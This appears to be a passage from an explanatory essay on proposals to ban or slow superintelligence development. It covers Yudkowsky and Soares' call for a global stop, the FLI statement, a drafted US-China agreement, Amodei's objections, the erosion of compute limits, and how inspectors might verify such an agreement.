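Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think pacing is not enough. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that present methods cannot reliably give a superintelligence the goals its makers intend, and that people would not get a second attempt. They want every country to stop. Governments would ban research into more efficient AI and put powerful AI chips under international monitoring. The limit for anyone outside the monitoring system could be as low as eight of the best chips of 2024. As a last resort, states would have to be willing to destroy a data centre that broke the rules.

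If extinction is nearly certain, as they believe, the benefits cannot justify going ahead. Under even the most permissive of Bostrom's simple models, launching is not worthwhile when the risk is above about 97%. Someone who puts the risk at 5% or 10% has much less reason to accept an indefinite ban, and a policy of bombing data centres risks war.

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, asks only for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that people can develop it safely and controllably. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, were among the first to sign. The statement says when a ban should end, but not how to enforce it or who decides that scientists agree. The AI Futures Project instead wants to delay superintelligence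 until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, also at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have drafted an agreement to implement a ban. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the size of AI training runs and stop dangerous AI research. People would keep access to current AI applications that are safe. Scientists would therefore keep protein predictors and many of today's assistants, but give up the much more capable automated researchers that hopes for very fast medical progress depend on.

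A ban would remove most of the danger from AI systems more capable than people if countries obeyed it. It would do less about the danger from today's models, which can already help with hacking and some biology.

A fixed limit on computing power would also weaken every year as algorithms improve. If the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, then after five years developers could do within the limit what would have needed 243 times as much computing at the start. At the higher estimate of sixfold a year, the factor is almost 7,800. A lasting ban therefore has to cover research on algorithms, which is much harder to detect than a large data centre. But the limit itself might slow that research if important ideas, like the Transformer, show their full advantage only in large experiments.

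Amodei rejects both stopping and pausing as infeasible and undesirable. He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build AI safely. His position depends most on the third reason, because he says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. There is little independent evidence that companies can build AI safely, since METR attributed the low risk in July mainly to the models' limited capabilities.

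### Verification and rivalry between states

Some of these limits are much easier to check than others. Inspectors can count advanced chips, because few companies make them and large data centres use a lot of electricity. A waiting period is harder to verify, because a company can use a new model for its own research without releasing it. An outsider would need to see internal records of which model did which work. Amodei proposes placing evaluators inside each company, with roughly the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun to host some. Nobody has a good way to detect a small team secretly working on a better algorithm.

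The size of a country's lead in AI limits how long it can slow down alone without falling behind. Amodei says that American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If safety research needs an extra year, the United States could perhaps slow down alone, and it could lengthen its lead with export controls on chips. If ten years are needed, it would have to reach an agreement with China. Lifland thinks the research needs many years. He wants the United States to pause AI research soon, partly to show China that it is serious, then negotiate, and resume as slowly as it safely can if China refuses. Amodei also favours talks with China, but seems to think that companies and democratic governments can make the risk very small largely on their own.

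A unilateral pause uses up part of the lead before anyone knows whether China will agree. Export controls preserve the lead, but Chinese officials may suspect that an agreement combined with controls is meant to keep their country behind permanently. As a first step, the two governments have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. It sets no limits on either side, but it could help each tell an accident from an attack.

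An agreement deters cheating only if inspectors discover the cheating in time for others to respond. Suppose a state that secretly resumed its research would need 12 months to build a superintelligence, and inspectors would notice after three. The other states would have nine months to react. If automated research made the secret project five times faster, it would finish in less than two and a half months, before the inspectors noticed. Governments that want an enforceable limit would therefore do better to agree on one before AI systems do most of the research.
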